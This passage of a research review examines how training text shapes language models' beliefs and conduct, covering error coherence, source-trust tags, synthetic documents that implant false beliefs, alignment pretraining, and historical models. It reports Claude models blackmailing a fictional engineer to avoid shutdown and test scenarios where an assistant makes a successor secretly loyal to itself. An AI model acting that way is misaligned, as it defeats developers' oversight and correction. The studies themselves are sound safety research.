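Whether errors are scattered or coherent matters even for a model with no tendency to favour true statements. Suppose 40 per cent of the documents about a battle give the right date, and the other 60 per cent are spread evenly over twelve wrong dates. Each wrong date then appears in only 5 per cent of the documents, so a model that outputs its most probable answer will give the right date, but it will give a wrong one if the 60 per cent all agree on the same wrong date. Krestnikov's models showed a similar pattern. When they had to write out a solution, the 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 52.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 35.5 per cent for those trained on coherent errors.

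Frequency also matters more when errors are coherent. The model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the solutions followed a single false rule, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did. When each correct solution competed with four random errors, it made up only 20 per cent of the solutions but received 36 per cent of the probability from a model with 86 million parameters. This 16-point advantage fell to 11 points among answers of equal length. "Prevailing opinion" is therefore a poor guide to what a model will say unless we also know whether the people who disagree with that opinion agree with one another.

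Many falsehoods that matter in public life are coherent, such as a conspiracy theory or an official lie that gives thousands of people the same wrong answer. In a test closer to ordinary text, Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The models didn't favour the original paragraphs over these consistently altered ones. Replacing each name at random seemed to mislead the models much less, but only on the pairwise test, which a model that merely matched frequencies would also pass almost every time.

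The result may not apply directly to public questions, because public text isn't evenly balanced and usually shows who is speaking. A false theory about vaccines also has to fit with hospital records, textbooks and reports of outbreaks, whereas the false rule about brackets only had to fit its own problems. Other evidence might therefore give truth an advantage that it lacks in these corpora. Krestnikov found that adding a chain of checks to the problems helped the correct answer against a coherent rule in the pairwise test, but did not measure the effect on the share. On the other hand, arithmetic may be unusually favourable to truth, since one short procedure generates all the correct answers, while no such procedure generates the names of election winners.

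Krestnikov makes no claim about the models that companies deploy, which are far larger. The nine-point preference may also depend on the model's design, because a 413-million-parameter model of an older design showed almost none. The mathematics supports a narrower conclusion, that predicting contradictory text doesn't by itself make a model reject a falsehood that is consistent and common. Experiments with further training on Chinese state news, which belong with the evidence on state-controlled media, come closer to real political questions.

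### Learning which sources to trust

Krestnikov removed every sign of where a solution came from. People rely heavily on such signs, and a model could in principle do the same during training. Text from Wikipedia helps predict many other documents, usually more than an anonymous post does, so a model would benefit from learning more from Wikipedia.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) tested this idea in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They further trained an existing 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about famous people, replacing each name with a random string such as "xyz". Other training examples stated whom a string stood for, for example that xyz was Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two tags, also random strings. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the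 answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the second tag never did. For example, a statement with the second tag might identify a string as Socrates when all the answers about it fitted someone else.

The researchers then trained the model on new statements about new people, with both tags but no questions or answers that could confirm the statements. In tests, the model made more use of the statements that carried the reliable tag. The tags had no prior meaning, so the model must have learned in the first round of training to learn more from statements with that tag. This is closer to a standard of evidence than any single fact about Cleopatra is.

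The effect was small in the main test and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. It grew when the tag was a more reliable guide to accuracy and disappeared when the statement mentioned the person before the string. However, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one. This is hard to reconcile with the simple account of the effect, and the researchers have no explanation for it.

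Even if the effect is robust, "reliable" in this experiment means "in agreement with the rest of the training text". A truthful newspaper in a corpus full of propaganda would count as unreliable. The model can also rely too heavily on a source's record. In one variation, the normally reliable tag sometimes accompanied false statements. If the tag was right often enough, the model's answers followed these false statements more closely than the correct question-and-answer pairs it had seen about the same people. Relying on a source's record is reasonable when nothing else is available, but Merton's universalism and Rauch's rule against personal authority both require that evidence be able to override that record.

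Developers could label documents with their source during pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters trained with each document's web address placed before its text. The researchers left the addresses out for the last tenth of training so that the finished models would also work without them. The models learned faster, and users could steer them by putting a suitable address, real or invented, before a prompt. After replacing the addresses with scrambled codes and running other tests, the researchers concluded that addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

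Later studies examined what information a web address contains. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) tested full addresses as well as labels for topic and educational quality, and found that prediction improved faster with full addresses than without them. *Beyond URLs* (2025) separates the name of the site, such as en.wikipedia.org, from the rest of the address. The site name mostly indicates a document's format and quality, while the rest indicates its topic. Giving the model only the site name helped, but less than the full address did.

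These results fit the account of a model as a cast of authors, since an address helps the model infer whose text it is predicting. They don't establish that the model learns to trust better sources more, because a model can learn to write like an encyclopedia after an encyclopedia's address and like a gossip site after a gossip site's without favoring either one's claims when they disagree. To test for trust, researchers would have to give models trained with addresses new, conflicting claims from sites with different track records, remove the addresses, and see which claims the models repeat.

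### Implanting a false belief

Other researchers have trained a model on a single false claim that contradicts what it had already learned. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 such claims, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents as if the claim were true, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant from Meta, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. This method is called synthetic document finetuning.

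They defined "belief" by three things they could measure: whether the model uses the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly, keeps asserting it under challenge, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. For the cake claim, indirect tasks included writing the code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, where the claim matters because hotter ovens wear out sooner. To challenge the model, they told it that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also had a second model argue with it for four turns.

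Training on the invented documents worked well for most claims. The models used the claims in related tasks and, when challenged, often defended them with details from the documents. Stating a claim in the prompt also affected related tasks, but the models gave it up much more readily when challenged. Extra reasoning made little difference. One model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F recalled that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

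Claims that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. The researchers also trained classifiers on the internal activity of a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These caught most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events.

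The documents had an unusual advantage because they all agreed, so the result does not show that a model will believe anything it reads often enough. The researchers found that clear and consistent repetition of the claim mattered much more than whether the documents looked realistic. They also rewrote the documents to attribute the claim to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody, which made no noticeable difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat on certain tests, though it also made the documents more generic.

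This result is compatible with the finding that models learn which tags to trust, because the two experiments gave models different evidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained theirs on a long record of one source being right and another being wrong. In the cake experiment every source agreed, so the training data gave the model no basis for choosing between them. Famous names alone evidently didn't add much. A careful human reader might also have accepted forty thousand unanimous documents, but would probably have wanted to know whether they all came from one author, as these did.

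Standing firm in a debate is also ambiguous evidence. A model that knows the correct baking temperature should resist a user who insists on the wrong one, but a model that stubbornly holds to 450°F would behave the same way. Simple insistence can't distinguish the two. A test would have to check whether the model responds to evidence, for example by changing its answer after seeing a documented baking trial but not after mere repetition.

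Tests of retraction usually put the journal's notice in the prompt, where information tends to influence a model less than information from training does. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen that influence by training models on documents paired with a tagged list of facts, so that they would later treat any facts in such a list as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but under repeated push-back the models held on to the facts less firmly than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. A model that keeps citing a retracted trial may therefore be doing so because its training text outweighs the notice, rather than because it rejects the norm of correction.

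A model trained on the retraction notice instead could learn the claim and miss the withdrawal, because the notice has to repeat the claim to withdraw it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) mentions evidence, in its review of the field, that models learn poorly from documents containing negations.

### Stories about how an AI behaves

A model might also learn how to act from descriptions of how others act. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this with text about AI. Much of that text, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. The experimenters pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. One model received ordinary web text, and another the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two received the ordinary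 text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, which described AI systems behaving well in one case and badly in the other.

The experimenters then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. The table gives the share of choices that were misaligned, meaning they went against what the developers intended. The scenarios in the first column were like situations covered in the invented documents. Those in the second column were drawn from textbooks, and the experimenters wrote no documents to match them.

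| Text about AI in the corpus | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 per cent on the other scenarios is more informative than the fall from 45 to 9 per cent, which may reflect learned answers because each scenario in that test had nearly 3,000 documents describing the right choice in a similar situation. Adding stories of good behaviour worked better than removing discussion of bad behaviour. Many of the added stories described an AI that considered the bad option and explained why it didn't take it, which may be why they helped, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of these explanations from that of the happy endings.

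Post-training narrowed the gap between the models but did not close it. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made the misaligned choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on extra positive documents. The model trained on stories of bad behaviour also behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. The experimenters suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Adding documents only near the end of base-model training achieved most of the benefit, so a developer would not need to restart training from scratch.

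These effects are impressively large, but choosing between two written options is very different from acting. The models were too weak for longer tasks with tools, and the experimenters could afford only one training run for each condition. Post-training also omitted the reinforcement learning that companies now use heavily.

The documents mostly reported how AI systems behave, and the model's own choices changed to match. If the same holds for other roles, a corpus that described researchers hiding failed experiments could teach a model to do the same, even if every document disapproved. This is a conjecture, since the experiment covered only the role of an AI assistant.

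### Texts that explain principles

Anthropic has tried to teach its models the reasons behind good conduct. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's published principles as crucial to training. In earlier tests, Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models on documents about the principles, together with fictional stories about admirable AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not specifically about blackmail.

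The same researchers compared showing a model the right action with also explaining the reasons for it. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant declined to do something unethical in situations much like the test. This reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they replaced the answers with ones that discussed the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, worked equally well. The model trained on this advice also scored better on a broader assessment of conduct, although its training conversations did not include the kind of situation used in the main test.

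Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining principles can work better than demonstrating behaviour, and that doing both works best. The comparison is only suggestive, because the better answers differed in more than the reasons they gave. For the advice conversations, a model had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct rose from 1 to 19 per cent. More careful answers of any kind might therefore account for part of the improvement. The researchers work for the company whose models they tested, so it helps that an outside group has examined a similar method under harsher conditions.

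Baines and colleagues invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A charter tells the clerks to choose, from the crews skilled enough for the voyage, the one that has had the fewest voyages that year. The charter never mentions price. It resembles a legal norm more closely than most of what researchers have taught to language models, because it is a public procedure that selects a crew without regard to what the clerk would gain. The rival policy is to hire the cheapest crew.

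The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then gave it 8,192 practice cases in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so that the practice could not show whether the right policy was to follow the charter or to choose the cheapest option. In new cases where these policies led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, because the documents had determined which policy it learned from the practice.

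In another run, the researchers changed 164 of the practice cases, or 2 per cent, so that the answer favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, its answers still gave the charter's clauses correctly and expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. In terms of the three levels of absorption, the model still stated the norm but rarely followed it, so questions about its principles alone would not have revealed the change.

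The model trained without contrary cases kept choosing the charter's crew as the extra cost rose, which is a modest example of holding to a norm. After training that included the 2 per cent of contrary cases, the model followed the charter less often as the cost rose.

The model also had trouble applying rules that it had read about but never practised. To test this, the researchers used practice cases that clearly followed the charter but called for only five of its seven clauses. On the other two, reading the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed these clauses in use with documents that only described them. In a second setting, an invented programming language, practice on some rules made models less likely to follow the others.

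When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples, a model trained on the charter often reasoned about the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. It isn't clear whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Explaining principles may still help despite these results. In Anthropic's work, the later training was mostly consistent with the documents, and the improvement survived reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues tested later examples that were ambiguous or contradictory. Their post-training was much shorter than a company's, they ran most conditions only once, and companies may have better unpublished methods. But real training data surely contain some examples that contradict the developer's principles, and a method that can fail when 2 per cent of examples are bad would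 need very clean data.

### Claims, conduct and standards of evidence

Training on chosen text can clearly change what a model says about a particular claim, and the change can spread to related tasks, such as writing code for an oven or a budget for a bakery. Such training can also change how a model behaves in situations that the documents never described. It is much less certain that training can change a model's standards of evidence, because few of these experiments looked for such a change. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts and say that implanting normative beliefs has yet to be tested. The documents about AI behaviour and Anthropic's principles covered honesty, among other things, but the main tests were for blackmail, sabotage and similar misconduct, and a model that stopped doing these things could still cite fabricated data.

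Learning to trust a tag comes closest to learning a scientist's standard for judging claims, because it changed how the model treated claims it had not yet seen. But scientists must also be able to reject a trusted source's claim when the argument against it is stronger. The models that accepted errors because they carried a normally reliable tag had not learned to do this.

An experiment could test for such a standard by combining these methods. Researchers could invent a field of science, with journals and disputes, and train one model on documents explaining why its scientists stop relying on a paper once its data prove false. They would train a second model on documents about the same field without the explanations. Neither model's training text would include the papers used in the test. The researchers would then give both models new findings, withdraw some of them, and check whether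 the models' conclusions changed, including on questions that depended only indirectly on the withdrawn findings.

The comparison would need a third model, trained on documents that only list which papers the field has rejected. If that model did just as well on new papers, the explanations would have added nothing. The researchers should also repeat the test after mixing in a few examples of scientists who keep citing withdrawn work, because real corpora contain many of them.

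## Models trained only on old texts

A *historical language model* learns only from text written before a chosen date, such as 1913. Developers train it in much the same way as a modern model. Comparing the two is a natural experiment because many opinions, including those about race, marriage and physics, have changed since then, while many rules for settling questions have changed less. Physicists in 1913 already published their measurements, and judges already gave reasons for their decisions. If models absorb methods as well as opinions, a historical model and a modern one should often start from different conclusions but react in similar ways to the same new evidence.

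Asking a modern model to pretend it is 1913 is no substitute for training one only on old texts. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a prompt doesn't reliably remove what the model knows about later events.

### How developers build them

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call models trained only on old texts "vintage" in *Introducing talkie*. They built one of the largest, talkie-1930, whose English corpus includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law, and so contains plenty of scientific and legal argument. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller English model, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913*. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who argue for such models in *History LLMs*, belong to the team behind Ranke-4B, a family of models with several cut-off dates. Kocur (2026) trained three small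 Polish models for about $104 (*Wieszcz-XIX*). *Lüshi-1840* (2026) is a model of Classical Chinese.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens in the corpus | Last year of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | 349 million | 6.7 billion | 1918 |

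talkie-1930 has a modern twin, trained on a collection of web pages called FineWeb. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers' list of their models, the twins have the same architecture and used the same amount of computation in training. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the field, but the date of the text is not the only difference. talkie-lm warns in its software notes that the two corpora also cover different subjects. If the twins disagree about a legal question, the reason could be that one of them read more law.

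Post-training is difficult for these models because sample answers usually come from living people or modern models. talkie's developers took sample answers from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias, but then trained the model further with a language model judging its answers. Luo and colleagues object that such a judge brings back modern habits. To train TypewriterLM, they used only answers whose words came from a passage written before the cut-off, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". However, a modern model wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples, and a model also judged which examples to keep.

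### What a model does with events it has never read about

The cut-offs work, at least roughly. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured the probability each model assigned to their descriptions. Historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-offs, while a modern model of similar size showed no such change. In Kocur's tests, the largest Polish model assigned later vocabulary about an eighth of the probability per byte that it assigned to period vocabulary.

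When Kocur had this model complete sentences about events later than its training text, it fitted them into the world that text described. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It made Poland's entry into the European Union a dynastic union in 1669. A base model only continues the text it is given, so it did not admit ignorance as a careful person would.

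The spelling of Kocur's model shows how closely such models follow their corpus. Polish periodicals of the time were split between an older type of spelling (*komisya*) and a newer one (*komisja*). Given neutral prompts, the model used the newer type 27 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent in corpus text that Kocur had kept out of training. The difference was well within the margin of error. After four passages that used only the older type, the share fell to 3 per cent. An ideal predictor would do the same, and the model probably treats the period's opinions in this way too.

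### Twelve moral questions for a model of 1930

Yakura and colleagues made the most systematic study of a historical model's moral views. They chose twelve questions from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Each question had to ask for a moral judgement and make sense to a reader in 1930. The topics were married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, physical punishment of children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for guns, and the employment of an openly gay teacher. The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence without moral vocabulary, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is".

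The researchers sampled 25 answers to each sentence from both talkie-1930 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then picked one to represent each model, normally one that agreed with its majority verdict. talkie called spanking "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse" and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful". The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. The researchers chose contested topics, so this result doesn't show how often the models would disagree on moral questions in general. GPT-5.5 also tended to avoid taking sides, so the researchers restricted it to two possible verdicts.

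It is unclear how well talkie's answers match the opinions of its own time. The researchers compared its answers to the eight Gallup questions with the majority view in the oldest available poll for each, and five matched. Flipping a coin for each question would do at least that well 36 per cent of the time. The polls also date from 1936 to 1969, after the model's cut-off, so a mismatch could mean that opinion had changed by then.

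The answers are also weak evidence of how talkie reasons. When the sentence continued with "because", the model tended to repeat its verdict as the reason, so the researchers changed the wording, asked for at most twelve words and discarded incoherent or circular answers. The remaining reasons are therefore better than the model's typical ones. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers used the base model or the chat version. This matters because the chat version had learned from etiquette manuals, which are full of moral advice.

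The researchers used these answers in a trial with 240 people in the United States and Britain to test whether talking to the model would weaken the common belief that people used to be more moral. Each participant chatted with one of the two models and tried to predict its answers to four of the twelve sentences, with feedback after each attempt. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people today and people about 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

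Among participants who talked to talkie, the average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the rating of people today hardly changed. The gap between past and present shifted by 0.79 points more than among those who talked to GPT-5.5. These ratings measure the participants' views, and they would have come out the same if talkie had misrepresented 1930 convincingly. Participants also knew which kind of model they were talking to. The researchers warn against treating the model as a person from the period.

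The free conversations may reveal more about norms than the ratings do. Participants often pointed out that talkie's answers supported equality in the abstract but contradicted it when they turned to particular groups. In terms of the three levels of absorption, the model stated the norm without following it. This evidence is informal, because participants went looking for such contradictions and the paper doesn't report how many pointed one out. But many writers before 1931 also praised equality in some passages and denied it in others, so a model could have learned to do both from them.

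### Antisemitism in the Polish models

Kocur documents similar behavior in models that produced antisemitic text. Given the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase from the period, a model of 107 million parameters continued with a stock figure of the antisemitic press, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest model wrote in the style of a population study and invented its numbers. Its text gave 700,000 foreign Jews in one place and, three lines away, 82,000 in the whole province. It had learned the style of a statistical argument but not the rule that the figures must be consistent. A model this small often contradicts itself, so the failure may have little to do with the subject.

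The heading itself makes such text likely, so Kocur also tried 2,577 neutral prompts. The largest model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 320 of its continuations. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. This suggests that roughly 1 per cent of all the model's continuations were prejudiced, but with only three cases the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

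Using a modern model to read the rest would have been quicker, but the results could have depended heavily on which model was used. Kocur gave five modern models written criteria and an earlier set of 301 continuations, and the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest. The same problem could affect any study that uses a single modern model to grade historical ones.

### Speaking from one particular past

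A period has no single viewpoint. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was for Western education in India. A British government commission wrote in 1882 that his advocacy had been decisive, but an Indian nationalist historian wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced Western education themselves before Macaulay's famous memorandum. Both texts date from before talkie's cut-off.

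The benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question describes who is supposed to be answering, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. One version tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the real period answer than to several wrong or anachronistic ones, which allows a direct comparison of talkie with its twin.

| Task | talkie-1930 (base) | Web twin |
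|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in period text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Passages written from a given viewpoint | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Training on old text clearly helps, but talkie's 24.9 per cent on viewpoints is unimpressive, because guessing among three to seven wrong options and one right one would score roughly 13 to 25 per cent. Some of talkie's lead over its modern twin must also come from style, since a modern model assigns higher probability to modern phrasing regardless of content. The twin's score on gaps may therefore understate how much it learned about the period.

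The order reversed when models had to write their own answers. On questions that called for a passage from a given viewpoint, talkie's chat version scored 32.9 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4. Answers from real period texts average 90 on this scale. talkie also tended to sound about 13 years too modern, while GPT-6 Astra missed the requested date by four years. Underwood and colleagues point out that a model trained on a century of text may not be able to tell one decade from another.

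The viewpoint affects the scores. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong descriptions, its score on these passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3. Even the best modern models exaggerate the past, writing what people today imagine people thought then. They use "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have said them and make female characters too pious. A Claude model judged the content of the answers, which adds some uncertainty, though human readers also tended to prefer the higher-scoring model's answers.

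These results show a drawback to using either model to study norms. A modern model writes better, but its training text covers what happened after the period, including what historians later said about the period's mistakes. talkie knows much less about later events but is much worse at following instructions, so if it fails a test of scientific reasoning, it may have misunderstood the task.

### What survived, and what happened to it

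A historical model's answers reflect the surviving texts of its time, which may not represent what most people thought. SourceForge's *History LLMs*, a copy of the Ranke-4B project page, describes such models as "aggregate witnesses" to the textual culture of their era. Most people in 1850 published nothing, and texts reached the corpora only if they survived, were collected by a library and were scanned. About 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from the digitised books of Harvard Library. Parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, together make up about half of one per cent, though the Harvard books also include science and law. Nearly four-fifths of Kocur's corpus comes from a single library in Kraków, and most of the corpus consists of periodicals.

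Scanning can scramble text in ways that especially damage arguments. Kocur tried to correct twenty short passages by hand. In eleven, the errors were minor, affecting 0.68 per cent of characters. The other nine were beyond repair, often because the software had mixed lines from neighbouring columns or broken off mid-clause. Readers can cope with a misspelled word, but a passage no longer shows how anyone reached a conclusion if the reasons for it have ended up in another article.

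Cleaning the text causes further losses. One of Kocur's filters removed lines in which too few words consisted of letters, and those lines contained 52 per cent of all the digits. They included tables and price lists as well as scanning debris, so the text left for training has less of the period's data relative to its assertions.

Later text also gets into these collections. Kocur's raw collection had 331 documents containing the word "hitler", although the catalogues dated everything to 1918 or earlier. After removing these and thousands of other documents, Kocur still found some text that was certainly later, such as modern translations of old works. Kocur estimates that known leaks make up between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the corpus. Luo and colleagues report that talkie can name the American president of 1936. A few leaked pages will hardly change a model's general outlook, but they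 can invalidate a test of whether it can work out a later discovery for itself.

Finally, these models are weak. On an easy set of school science questions, TypewriterLM's base model got 43.3 per cent right and talkie's 55.8 per cent, compared with 77.4 per cent for a modern model with only 4 billion parameters. On a harder set, TypewriterLM scored 27.9 per cent, little better than guessing among four options. Some of the questions may involve things that could not have appeared in the historical models' training text, which would explain part of the gap.

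Post-training can weaken these models further. In the Chronologic comparison of probabilities, talkie's score on knowledge and inference fell from 44.0 per cent in the base model to 25.1 per cent in the chat version. An experimenter who tested only the chat version might blame the old texts for a weakness introduced by post-training.

### Old conclusions or old methods?

The evidence so far mostly concerns models' conclusions. Historical models give answers that sound like their period, and the Polish ones repeat its prejudices. This does not show that they merely echo opinion. A careful physicist in 1904 had good reasons to believe in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, so a model that applied scientific methods well but had only the evidence of 1904 might also conclude that the ether existed. To test a model's methods separately from its conclusions, an experimenter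 has to supply evidence that the period did not have.

Some of the models suit this purpose well. AlphaNeural's *gpt1905 d34* describes a model of 3.29 billion parameters trained on text that stops just before Einstein's papers of 1905. The text covers Max Planck's early work but not the photon. A fair test of scientific norms would describe an invented experiment in the language of 1905, with results that count against an accepted theory, and measure how much the results lower the probability the model assigns to the theory. A control prompt would replace the results with a famous professor's assertion that the theory is wrong. If the model had absorbed the period's methods, the results should lower the probability more than the assertion does. Asking the model to invent relativity would be a poor test of these norms, since nearly every physicist of the time would have failed.

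The same experiment could test Merton's universalism by changing the nationality of the person who made the measurements. A family of models like Ranke-4B, with one cut-off before the First World War and others after it, could show whether training on wartime text makes a model give less weight to foreign results.

In law, the experimenter could give talkie an invented precedent and a new case with the same facts, then vary the religion or nationality of the parties. Judges were supposed to treat like cases alike, while much of the period's press would have taken sides. The test would have to avoid areas where the law itself discriminated, because following precedent and following prejudice would lead to the same verdict there. The experimenter would also need to run the test on the web twin. If neither twin can apply a precedent even when the parties are neutral, the models are probably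 too small for the test. If both can, but only talkie's verdict changes with the parties' religion or nationality, then talkie has learned the method but the period's prejudice overrides it.

Nobody appears to have run these comparisons on a historical model. Chronologic comes closest, with some questions that require inference, many of them from period textbooks, and others that test whether a model declines to answer what people at the time could not have known. But its main results combine both kinds with questions of fact. There is even less evidence on democracy. Yakura and colleagues asked about women in high office, but not about tolerating opposition or accepting a lost election. TypewriterLM's training text includes a century of parliamentary debates, and fifteen of its training dialogues take their answers word for word from speeches of the 1850s and 1860s, but it is not known whether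 the model would favour letting political opponents speak.

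## Counting opinions in training data and comparing them with models

Models trained on historical text learn from whatever libraries happened to keep. Developers of modern models start with far more web text than they use, and their selection affects which opinions and ways of arguing are most common in the training data. Some developers publish their corpora, so researchers can count the political opinions in them and compare the counts with the opinions that models express.

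### From web crawl to corpus

*GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a dataset built from FineWeb, lists the steps used to select pages for FineWeb, the web collection used to train talkie's modern twin. FineWeb's developers extracted the text of pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive. A blocklist removed adult sites, and a language classifier kept pages that it scored at 0.65 or more for English. Further rules removed repetitive pages and obvious junk. The developers also deleted near-duplicates, but only within each crawl, so a page that stayed online for years could appear many times. About 15 trillion tokens remained.

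These steps affect any count of opinions. If 500 sites copy the same news agency story, removing near-duplicates leaves roughly one document per crawl, however many people read the story. None of the steps targets propaganda, so government-scripted news can pass through.

Many developers then filter for quality, although *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out that "high-quality" has no settled definition. A common method is to train a small classifier to recognise text that resembles a trusted collection. Google's PaLM model used Wikipedia, books and a selection of web pages as the trusted text, according to *Data Caricatures* (2025). For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, developers instead had Llama 3 70B rate 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 removed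 about 92 per cent of the text, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on the remaining text.

Developers also add whole collections of encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and computer code, and may show the model some of these more than once. If encyclopedia pages make up 1 per cent of a corpus, showing them four times raises their share of the text the model trains on to almost 4 per cent.

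### Scholarly norms or an educated tone

A filter that kept only text with reasons and sources would help a model learn the norms of science and law, but existing filters mostly measure other things. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined the kind of filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, which favoured text resembling mainstream news and Wikipedia. The filter gave higher scores to text by authors from wealthy, urban and educated backgrounds. However, the study's statistical model explained only a small part of the variation in scores, so the filter was far from a simple test of social class.

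Newer filters that imitate a language model's ratings also respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages to look like Wikipedia articles, keeping the information and changing only the presentation. The average score from FineWeb-Edu, one such filter, rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas. About 6 per cent of the rewritten pages passed the filter although the originals had scored 2 or less. Some of these gains may be deserved, because rewriting can make a muddled page clearer, but it doesn't make a made-up statistic more reliable.

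Part of the problem is the ratings that the filter imitates. When people rated 100 of the pages using the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages. A language model's own sensitivities can also affect the labels it gives. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini sometimes labelled "shut up" as toxic when judging which lines to keep.

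The FineWeb-Edu classifier handles at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page of text, so it can't check whether the conclusion of a long paper follows from its data. FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, comes closer to selecting for a norm. According to *EngGPT2*, the FineMath classifier scores pages on how clear their logic is and how well they work through a solution step by step. This suits mathematics, where most of the evidence for a claim is on the page.

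Filters could still favour text that follows scholarly norms, because people who write like encyclopedia editors may also be more likely to check their facts. Researchers could test this directly by giving a filter pairs of papers that differ only in conduct, such as one version that reports the failed experiments and another that omits them. If both versions scored the same, the filter would be selecting for tone and subject, and any scholarly norms in the text it kept would be there because they tend to accompany that tone and subject.

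The results of filtering also depend on what people publish in each language. *propella-1* (2026) compared text in six European languages that had passed through the same process. The languages differed most in commercial slant and information density, and less in educational value and signs of reasoning.

### Counting left and right

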